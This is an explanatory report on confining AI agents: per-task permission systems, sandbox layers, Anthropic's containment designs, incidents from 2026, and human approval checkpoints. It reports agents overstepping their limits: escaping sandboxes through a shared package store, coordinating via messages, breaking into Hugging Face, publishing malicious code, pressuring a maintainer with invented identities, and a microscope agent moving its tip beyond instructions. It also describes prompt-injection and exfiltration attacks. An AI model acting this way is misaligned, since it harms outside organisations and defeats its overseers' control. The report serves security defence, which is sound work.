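A general rule for refunds may let a refund agent working on one complaint access other customers' orders, even though it has no reason to. Several research designs try to fit permissions to each task.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan from the user's request and never reads outside text. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot call tools. The program that runs the plan records where each piece of data came from and applies security policies before every tool call.

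Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of a contractor's email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outsider. The plan already exists and has no step for sending the list, and the model that reads the email cannot send anything. If the plan takes a recipient's address from the email, the attacker can still change that address. But the program tracks where the address came from, so a policy can block confidential data from being sent to it.

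*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic tasks with planted instructions, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later papers put more emphasis on lost usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds CaMeL much more secure than three simpler defences and calls the loss comparatively modest. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that CaMeL stopped every attack with only some models, and that the drop in completed tasks also varied by model.

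Some of this performance loss is inherent in the design because the first model has to plan without seeing the data, so it cannot plan for a request such as "do whatever this email asks". According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Other designs produce rules instead of a plan. In Progent, as *NOMOS* describes it, a language model writes rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. These rules can be very narrow, but the software will also strictly enforce any bad rule the model writes. The NOMOS system translates the operator's written policy into rules and verifies them before the agent starts, so no model is involved at run time. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), code compares each call with a plan for the task and sends only suspicious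 calls to a reasoning model. Most checks therefore use little compute, but the model's verdict on a suspicious call is a soft limit.

All these rules depend on knowing what a tool actually does. Adam and colleagues describe a tool that writes a file, as documented, but also sends usage data over the network, which could leak information about confidential code.

One design analyses the tool's code in advance and lists everything the tool might do. The developer also puts a small sandbox around each risky operation, such as writing a file. When the model calls the tool, policy software on the user's side compares the list with the policy for that call. It refuses the call or sends it on with precise limits, such as allowing the tool to write only in the project's folder. A complete system would also need proof that the tool's server is running the analysed code.

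Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three software-development scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful variant. They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed the recordings under four levels of protection.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
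| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each risky operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a user-requested change to a settings file because such changes are usually harmful, but it allowed a secret key to be sent out over a permitted network connection. Six cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the test relied on a correct policy being available for every call. The prototype shows that software can enforce permissions this narrow once someone has written them.

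He and Yu concentrate on how much scrutiny each request should get. Their software turns the agent's proposal into a contract that names the target, the conditions and a way to undo the change, and attaches evidence such as system measurements and the incident ticket. It then scores the possible consequences as a weighted sum:

risk = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, P is any increase in privileges, D is data sensitivity, I is irreversibility and U is uncertainty. Engineers tune the weights (the Greek letters) by replaying past incidents. A simple restart needs only a policy check, while a firewall change also needs automated reviewers and human signatures. No agent may delete audit logs.

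An approved request receives a signed certificate that is valid for a short time and only for that contract. Just before acting, the broker checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the system has not changed too much since approval.

He and Yu tested the design with 500 requests that three experts had labelled, running the set five times on one workstation with simulated targets. The software chose the same level of scrutiny as the experts in 96.8% of cases and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a system that sends every request to a person. It also admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%, equivalent to two of the 500. The certificate proves that a request went through the required steps, but the scoring and the reviews can still be wrong. He and Yu did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the scheme, and they reported no unsafe-admission rate for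 simpler controls.

### A laboratory agent with a fixed budget

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of enforcement to a real instrument. In a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses and runs experiments, the agent controls which samples go into a machine that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their components. The experiments compared six oxidant systems for making a dye, using 28 samples that chemists had prepared by hand.

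Before the campaign, the agent drafts its limits, which cover the objective, the measurement method, the permitted samples, the volume of each injection and the total number of injections. A researcher approves them once and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent can choose the next sample, submit it, interpret the result, repeat a failed measurement and end the campaign without asking again. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

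The agent can never approve a campaign, run an unregistered sample, exceed the approved samples or injection budget, take over the instrument while someone else is using it, delete records, or change the history of its own tool calls. It has no direct connection to the instrument. Software on the laboratory server checks each request against the approved limits, the records system confirms that the sample exists, and a program on the instrument's computer checks the method, the queue and the state of the machine.

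These checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Six would have repeated an identical call or queued the same sample twice, and two would have created a campaign that already existed. Two arrived while another session held the instrument, one when its queue was full, and one before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission. In the last case, the agent posted its request in the project's chat room and left the decision to the researcher.

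None of the 12 refusals involved an unapproved method or an injection over budget. The agent never tested those limits, so the campaign provides little evidence about whether they would withstand a determined attempt to break them.

The researcher, however, did get around the budget. About 20 minutes after approving 20 injections, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The software enforced whatever limit was in the record, though the campaign used exactly 20 injections. The software counted only injections within the campaign, so it left out 11 single injections that the agent had submitted before the approval.

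Liu and colleagues then measured how a tight budget affected the agent's results. They ran the same agent in 23 simulated campaigns, which returned the stored result for each sample it chose. With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best condition. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It usually reached the best sample at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

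A larger budget did not always help the agent find the best sample sooner. In the only simulated campaign with a budget of 28 injections, enough for every sample, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample on its 21st injection. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run, but it suggests that a cap can change how an agent works as well as when it stops.

### Restricting a microscope's critical functions

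*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose permissions are harder to enforce. The system, AILA, operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. AILA writes and runs new code for each task, so its possible actions do not fit on a short list of tools.

The team gave AILA 100 tasks on the real microscope and ran each task three times with each of four language models, which are now several generations old. The best, GPT-4o, completed 65% of the tasks. It failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its runs, and in some of these it did more than the user had asked. In one case, the user told it only to change the cantilever (the small arm that carries the tip), but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour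 "sleepwalking".

They responded by dividing the microscope's functions into general operations, such as setting up an image, and critical ones, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. AILA could read the documentation for general operations but not for critical ones, which the team reserved for trained people. They also instructed the model to write code only from the documentation it had and not to install software. The general operations were sufficient for any experiment, so in principle the restriction did not make AILA less useful. Mandal and colleagues decided against human review of risky actions because it would have slowed the laboratory down.

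AILA did not install outside software when asked to. The paper does not report how often AILA exceeded its instructions before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Withholding a manual is also weaker than blocking a command. A model might have learned the command in training or might guess it, and an instruction not to use it is a soft limit. The microscope's control software could provide a hard limit by rejecting critical commands from AILA's account. This would not have prevented the risky tip movements, however, because tip control is a general operation.

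### What action-by-action rules miss

Some harm comes only from a combination of permitted actions. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and later to publish the project online. Both requests are normal, but the file contains a secret key, so publishing the project makes the key public. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. In a longer example from He and Yu, an agent opens a firewall, widens an account's permissions, restores an older version of a service and exports its logs. A reviewer could find a good reason for each step and still miss that together they expose private data.

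Rules can take earlier actions into account. For example, one of Adam and colleagues' rules forbids sending data over the network once sensitive data is present in the session. Such rules easily become too broad. The version of their system that relied only on code analysis blocked every command-line instruction after the secret key appeared. Refusing an action late in a job can also leave the job half done, with some files changed and others not. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the actions for one request as a single transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. That could work for files, but an email sent partway through could not be undone.

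A permitted action can also serve the wrong purpose. A customer who lies about a broken parcel can get a refund that meets every condition of the rule. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that most attacks that succeed against a sound policy check manipulate the agent into misusing actions the policy allows. A cap limits the company's losses from such attacks, but the check cannot detect them.

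Rules also don't protect against hazards that nobody thought to include. The laboratory's software, for example, checks whether the agent may use the instrument, but not whether the experiment is chemically dangerous. Liu and colleagues propose adding a separate hazard assessment before a researcher approves the limits.

The refund check refuses any action that no rule covers, which prevents many unforeseen actions but also blocks useful ones. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, hard limits make agents less useful mostly because policies are incomplete. If the refund rules cover only orders, for example, the agent cannot refund a gift card. The company will find that gap in its log of refused calls. A harmful call that the rules allow is much harder to find, because in the log it looks like any other permitted action.

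## How a sandbox confines an agent, and where confinement has failed

A check on tool calls covers only actions that pass through the harness. Coding agents also write and run programs, and once a program has started, the harness can't monitor or control what it does, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A permitted program can also start another one that the operator would have refused. A sandbox therefore consists mostly of limits at the level of the operating system, which runs all these programs and can restrict each one, however it started.

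Suppose the water company wants an agent to predict which pumps will fail. The agent has to read years of maintenance records, write a program that looks for patterns, and run it. Nobody can list in advance everything that program might do, so the company instead limits what the program can access.

### The layers of a sandbox

The company first has to separate the agent's programs from everything else on the computer. The lightest method is to run them as ordinary programs but have the operating system block certain actions. They start almost instantly, but they share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel could let them out. A container gives the programs their own files and installed software but normally still shares the kernel. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software, has its own kernel. A program that takes over that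 kernel controls only the virtual machine, and to escape it still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory.

The next layer is the set of files that the agent can see. The company could give it a read-only copy of the maintenance records and one empty folder, called a workspace, for its program and results. The agent then cannot change a record or open the payroll. However, it also cannot use a file that nobody thought to include, and it can still ruin anything in the workspace.

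An agent that can read confidential records could send them to an outsider, by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in the data. A network allowlist blocks every connection except those to listed addresses. The pump agent might need only one, a site that supplies statistical software. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* calls limits on outgoing connections "the most underrated control for agent safety". They also slow work down a lot, because the agent stalls whenever it needs an unlisted site and somebody has to decide whether to add it.

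If the agent needs an access key, for example to download forecasts from a paid weather service, the company can keep the key outside the sandbox. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, describes how the commercial service Deno Sandbox did this. Programs inside the sandbox saw only a placeholder, which a relay outside the sandbox replaced with the real key when they contacted the approved address. An attacker who stole the placeholder would gain nothing. But while the sandbox is running, the agent can still do anything the account allows, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

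Resource limits cap memory, storage, processor use and running time. When Deno Sandbox launched in February 2026, each sandbox had at most 4 gigabytes of memory and a session could last up to 30 minutes. These caps keep a program stuck in a loop from slowing down everything else on the machine, but they can also stop a long, legitimate calculation before it finishes.

Finally, the company can delete the sandbox when the job is done. This removes leftover secrets, confidential code and anything an attacker installed. The next job starts from nothing, which is inconvenient for work that takes weeks, but anything the company saves to avoid this can carry a problem over. For instance, an instruction that an attacker plants in an agent's saved memory loads again every time the agent starts.

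### The controls NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, makes three limits mandatory in its guidance for coding agents. The agent must not connect to arbitrary sites, which blocks the simplest way to steal data or control the computer remotely. It must not write files outside its workspace, because computers run some of those files automatically. It also must not change any agent's configuration files, because some contain commands that run outside the sandbox. Even if these files are inside the workspace and the user would approve the change, only the user may edit them, by hand.

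The team recommends, but does not require, using a virtual machine, keeping secrets away from the agent, regularly disposing of the sandbox, and hiding files outside the workspace. If an operator leaves those files visible, the agent may be able to read a secret, and only the network limit would stop it from sending the secret out.

NVIDIA ranks the rules by authority. Company-wide bans on access to sensitive files come first, and no user can override them. Within the workspace, the agent may read and write without asking, except for the configuration files. The operator can then list exceptions, such as reading one key that a task needs. Everything else requires the user's approval each time, so that a single approval doesn't become a standing permission.

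The team based these recommendations on its experience of attacks and gives no figures for how many attacks they stop. The recommendations also concern what an agent can do to a computer, so all three mandatory controls can work perfectly while pump 7 fails because the pump agent's forecast was wrong. NVIDIA leaves it to users to catch such errors.

### Three designs at Anthropic

How tightly an operator can confine an agent depends on the agent's work and on who supervises it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox to cap that damage in each of its three main agent products.

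| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Anyone using the chat service | Software developers | Office workers |
| Where the agent's code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Local sandbox on the developer's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Blast radius | The container | The project's workspace | The folder the user shares |
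| Reliance on the user | None for confinement | Must understand technical commands | No technical judgement, but the user chooses the folder |
| Usefulness | Runs code and creates files, but cannot open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace | Works directly on the project with the developer's own tools | Works on the user's documents |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |

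Claude Code originally asked the developer before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks they were paying less attention to them. Anthropic then added the local sandbox, where the agent can read files and write in the workspace but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which is much more convenient for users and may leave them more attentive to the remaining prompts. But this drop does not show whether harmful actions became rarer.

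Claude Cowork's users may be unable to judge a technical command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Only the shared folder and Claude's own settings folder are visible inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Users or administrators can also let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them.

Anthropic made Cowork more useful or reliable by moving two parts of it out of the virtual machine, which left less of it confined. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent could not respond to the user. Anthropic moved the harness outside so that the agent could help diagnose the fault, but continued to run code inside. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.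 It also moved out the local connectors that link the agent to other software, partly because some of them have to work with databases on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which connectors to allow, as they would with any other program.

Isolating Cowork in a virtual machine also makes it harder for customers' security teams to monitor. The software that companies install on their computers to detect suspicious activity cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring. A company that confines an agent more tightly may therefore take longer to notice that the agent is misbehaving.

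### Failures in ordinary products

The weaknesses that Anthropic describes in these products were present in normal use, with the usual safeguards on. One involved the prompt that asks developers, before Claude Code starts work, whether they trust the project folder. Nothing in the folder was supposed to take effect until the developer answered, but Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, and settings can contain commands. Outsiders reported three flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the developer's agreement before reading the settings. NVIDIA's rule against changing configuration files would not have helped, because the dangerous settings came with the project, not from the agent.

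Another weakness was in Cowork's network allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work, and the designers assumed that traffic to an approved address was safe. But those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account, and that the sandbox, working as designed, did not block the transfer.

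Anthropic now admits only requests that carry the credential issued to that virtual machine. It also concludes that approving a destination grants access to every function reachable through it. The water company could make the same mistake with its pump agent. If it approves a site for downloading statistical software, and that site also lets visitors publish software, the agent could upload the maintenance records there.

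In February 2026, Anthropic tested a different assumption, that a user's instructions reflect what the user wants. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but told the agent to send secret credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The model's safeguards are designed to detect signs that instructions come from someone other than the user, but the user had entered this prompt. Limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instructions.

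Anthropic found that across its products, standard components such as the software that runs virtual machines held, while parts it had built around them failed. Security engineers have spent years attacking and repairing the standard components, but only a few people may have reviewed a company's own relay or allowlist. An operator therefore has good reason to write as little of its sandbox as possible.

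### Failures in tests with reduced safeguards

The most damaging failures of 2026 happened during tests of how well models could attack computer systems. Testers often switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so these cases are poor evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would break out. They do show what capable agents can do when the sandbox is the main safeguard.

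In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model the company never intended to release. A publicly known model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

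Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI meant to keep it off the internet and away from agents on other tasks. The agents had to install software, so they could fetch it from an internal package store that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, this setup was meant to let software in while reducing direct contact with the outside.

The company had assumed that agents would only read from the store. But many agents shared a login that also let them write to it, so they could leave messages for one another. Flaws in the store's software then gave them a route to the internet. As with Cowork's allowlist, the designers had approved a service for one purpose but given the agents access to all its other functions.

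The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a file that its task required but that it could not access from its sandbox. Agents faced similar dead ends in ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the behaviour. When a boundary makes a task impossible, a persistent agent has a reason to try to get past it, so agents also need an acceptable way to report that they cannot finish.

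Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login details they had found on the internet to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained some internal data and credentials for other systems. They were looking for solutions to the test and for information about how OpenAI would score the agents. Most already had the correct answers and continued only because they expected to be scored on their method too. They were not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

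The agents also ran code in a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who blamed a customer for leaving the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and said that Modal's isolation had held.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, despite earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The limits on each container did not protect the package store, which all the containers shared, and the agents' heavy traffic brought it down on 4 July.

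In response, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. The repair had left in place the arrangement that had failed, in which untrusted agents all used one service with an internet connection.

The later remedies go further. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. It also wants its controls to be independent of one another. In July, flaws in a single service had defeated both the separation between agents and the separation from the internet. The problem continued into late September. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

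OpenAI maintains that the guardrails in its products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. If so, the same sequence is less likely in ordinary use, but this is the company's own judgement, made after the event. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens finds the explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible and commends both companies for publishing them, but notes that outsiders cannot fully verify them without more detail about what happened.

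After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that six had affected real organisations in three separate incidents. The earliest was in April. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network and were told in their prompt that it was simulated and had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

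The model, Claude, therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. It targeted one company because that company had the same name as a fictional one in the test. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners removed it about an hour later.

Here the barrier that everyone was relying on did not exist, so the agents had nothing to defeat. The prompt probably made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat every target as legitimate. The testers could have exposed the open connection by having a small program try to contact an outside address before each run. Anthropic had records of what its agents did but found the incidents only when it reviewed those records, months later in at least one case.

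In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported further incidents, which are quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The institute had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations without the institute's approval. Of the 19 such actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber classifiers.

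In the worst of these incidents, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. By then, any test design that relied on agents to leave outsiders alone had failed. The safeguard that worked was the maintainer, who had no part in the test and refused the code.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, and six in 141,006 is about 0.004%. The institute's figure comes from one challenge in which agents could reach the internet, while Anthropic's covers a much larger collection of runs, most of which may have offered no such opportunity. The difference therefore does not show that the institute's agents were two thousand times more dangerous. Neither figure estimates the risk from an agent that answers customers or schedules inspections.

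### Would better sandboxes be enough?

Many security specialists regard the July incident as a failure to take ordinary precautions. In an interview with the technology news site The Stack, the critic Keirstead asks why OpenAI had not made outgoing connections physically impossible. High-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Keirstead prefers a design in which the agent requests software from a person or a separate agent, who puts it where the requesting agent can read but not change it. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with suitable software around it. He thinks the incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

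The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, agrees in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. He adds that buyers have had no good way to tell a strong sandbox from a weak one, and he recommends a scoring scheme that appeared in March 2026. The scheme gives a strength score from 0 to 4 to each layer of a sandbox, and to controls on the agent's actions and records of what it did. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, one that it cannot bypass but an administrator can reconfigure scores 2, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3.

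Such a scale would help an operator notice that its network "limit" is only a request. It would help less with an unknown flaw in an approved service, which agents used to get past OpenAI's network controls on 8 and 9 July. But not every weakness was new, and Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package store without repairing a flaw in its kernel that had been public for weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they argue that more capable agents will need better controls. Anthropic's experience supports this view. The company finds that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, and it has seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox that was adequate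 for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want funding to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes within companies so that people use them. Even an effective technique does little good if the organisation running the agent doesn't adopt it because it wants to save money or time.

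A more basic objection is that many agents need access that makes them dangerous. In Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, describes an agent that organises a birthday party. It needs the user's contacts, calendar, credit card and browser, and perhaps their private messages. A sandbox that withheld this access would prevent the agent from organising the party. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replies that agents can also protect privacy, for example by removing a person's details from every data broker after a six-word request. He expects developers to improve these products by using them. His reply is a reason to accept some risk, but it does not show how to confine the party agent.

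Thoughtworks puts the objection in more technical terms, using Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". An agent is likely to leak data if it reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive information and can communicate with the outside. Email involves all three because strangers can write to the inbox, the messages are private and the agent can send replies. Running the agent in a virtual machine would protect the rest of the computer but would not stop the agent from forwarding a confidential message through the email account it is supposed to use.

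Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, extends this to groups of agents. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in the package store. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines people's AI personal assistants doing the same through email or shared documents. This could create a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Every assistant could stay inside its own sandbox while the harmful instructions spread through permitted channels. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, but that nobody has yet seen a worm of this kind outside research.

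These arguments can be reconciled because the critics have different agents in mind. OpenAI's test did not require the agents to contact anyone. A one-way supply of software would have made the tasks slower and less convenient to work on, but still possible. Similarly, the pump agent can make its forecast from copied records with no connection at all. For agents like these, a better sandbox removes most of the danger to outsiders. A data diode can't do the same for an agent whose job is to exchange messages with strangers, because it lets data through in only one direction.

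The operator also has to control what such an agent does with its access. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's booking agent whose permissions covered which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Confinement determines whether the agent can reach the booking system, but a rule checked on each action has to determine which bookings it may change. Microsoft is combining the two approaches. According to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*, the company is adding containment to Windows as well as "guardian agents" that review other agents' actions before they happen, and its security chief has written that frontier models "cannot be trusted". If the guardian agents are AI models, their judgements are soft limits.

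The operator can also remove one part of the trifecta. An email agent that can write drafts but not send them, and has no other outside connection, cannot leak the inbox by itself. But it is less useful, because a person has to read every draft before sending it.

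## Human approval before an action

Operators use human approval for outgoing emails, large payments, deletions and other actions that a rule cannot safely allow or block by itself. At an approval checkpoint, the agent must wait for a person's decision. The harness can enforce this wait as a hard limit, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer reads the request before deciding.

### How an approval checkpoint works

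Suppose a refund agent needs a person's approval for any refund above $100. When a customer asks for $180 back for a broken lamp, the harness holds the tool call and puts a request in a supervisor's queue. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own triggers, such as purchases above a certain price. Unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, is the hardest trigger to write because the operator first has to know what is normal.

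The supervisor needs a short request that makes the risk clear, not a long log. For the lamp, the request might show the customer, the order, the amount and the reason the agent had to ask. The harness should take these facts from the tool call and the order database, not from the agent's own account. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and warned that agents might subtly nudge users towards approval.

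Approval requests from coding agents are often hard to judge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files contributed to 31 of 290 reports about agents and files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script, for example, lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. Before backing up a database, it tells the user that the original will not change. However, the explanation can be wrong if a model writes it.

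The supervisor's approval should cover one exact call, a refund of $180 on this order. If the agent could change the amount afterwards, it could make a payment that nobody had reviewed. A yes or no is enough for a refund. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a complicated plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the operator can require a written justification.

Approvals also need to expire. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command resembles a permitted one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask again. Permanent approvals are convenient, but users tend to make them too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing permissions for commands by June 2026. Many of these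 permissions allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same as allowing every command.

IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when reviewers are unreachable, so the customer with the broken lamp may have to wait until Monday. This default is safe only if waiting does no harm, which is often untrue in an emergency.

### Approving acts, plans, batches or exceptions

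An operator can ask people to approve each action, a whole plan, a batch of similar actions or only the exceptions. The following figures are illustrative and assume an agent that issues 200 refunds.

| What the person approves | Number of decisions | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund | 200 | A bad refund that looks like all the others |
| A plan for the whole job | 1 | A step that the plan described vaguely |
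| Lists of 20 refunds | 10 | One bad refund in a good list |
| Exceptions only | Perhaps 5 | A bad refund that no rule or classifier flagged |

Approving each act gives people the most chances to stop a mistake, so it suits actions that are rare and serious.

Reviewers see a plan before the agent starts work, when changes are easy to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. The main weakness of plans is that their wording can be ambiguous. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a shared server. A plan to "clean up old branches" could mean the user's own copies or everyone's. Plan approval is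 safer when hard limits restrict the agent to what the person approved, as in the self-driving laboratory, where software checked each request against the approved campaign.

Reviewing approval requests in batches lets a reviewer compare similar ones. Fifteen refunds to the same bank account stand out in a list but might look normal when reviewed one at a time. However, a reviewer who approves the whole list with one click also approves any bad requests in it.

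Requiring human approval only for exceptions takes the least time. Ghanem favours this approach for frequent, reversible actions, provided that people audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volume these audits will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

The result also depends on who defines the exceptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared approval of each action with permission rules that participants wrote themselves. Among the first 94 participants, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approval of each action, and 19 points less than an automatic mode. Only 16 of these participants wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval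 for the 25-point difference is about 10 to 40 points). The experiment gives a reason against leaving the rules to each user, but it does not show how rules written by a security team would perform.

Some agents ask the user to watch them work instead of approving their actions. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it directly on sensitive sites. Feng and colleagues point out that users may watch without paying attention, just as drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system must keep their hands on the wheel but may still stop concentrating.

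### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% in the figures it published in August 2026. These rates could be explained by approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows too many requests, and by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, however, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. To judge reviewers, an operator also needs an independent estimate of how many requests are wrong. If reviewers refuse a share r of requests and a share e are wrong, then:

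share of wrong requests caught ≤ r ÷ e

If audits find that 5% of an agent's requests are wrong but reviewers refuse only 1%, the reviewers have caught at most a fifth of the errors. A 93% approval rate means reviewers refuse 7% of requests, so it would prove poor review only if well over 7% of the requests were wrong.

As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports, citing Anthropic's research, that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic concludes that experienced users step in when the agent goes off track instead of checking every step. Some of the rise in interruptions is expected, since users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt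 to object. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more complex commands and work in groups.

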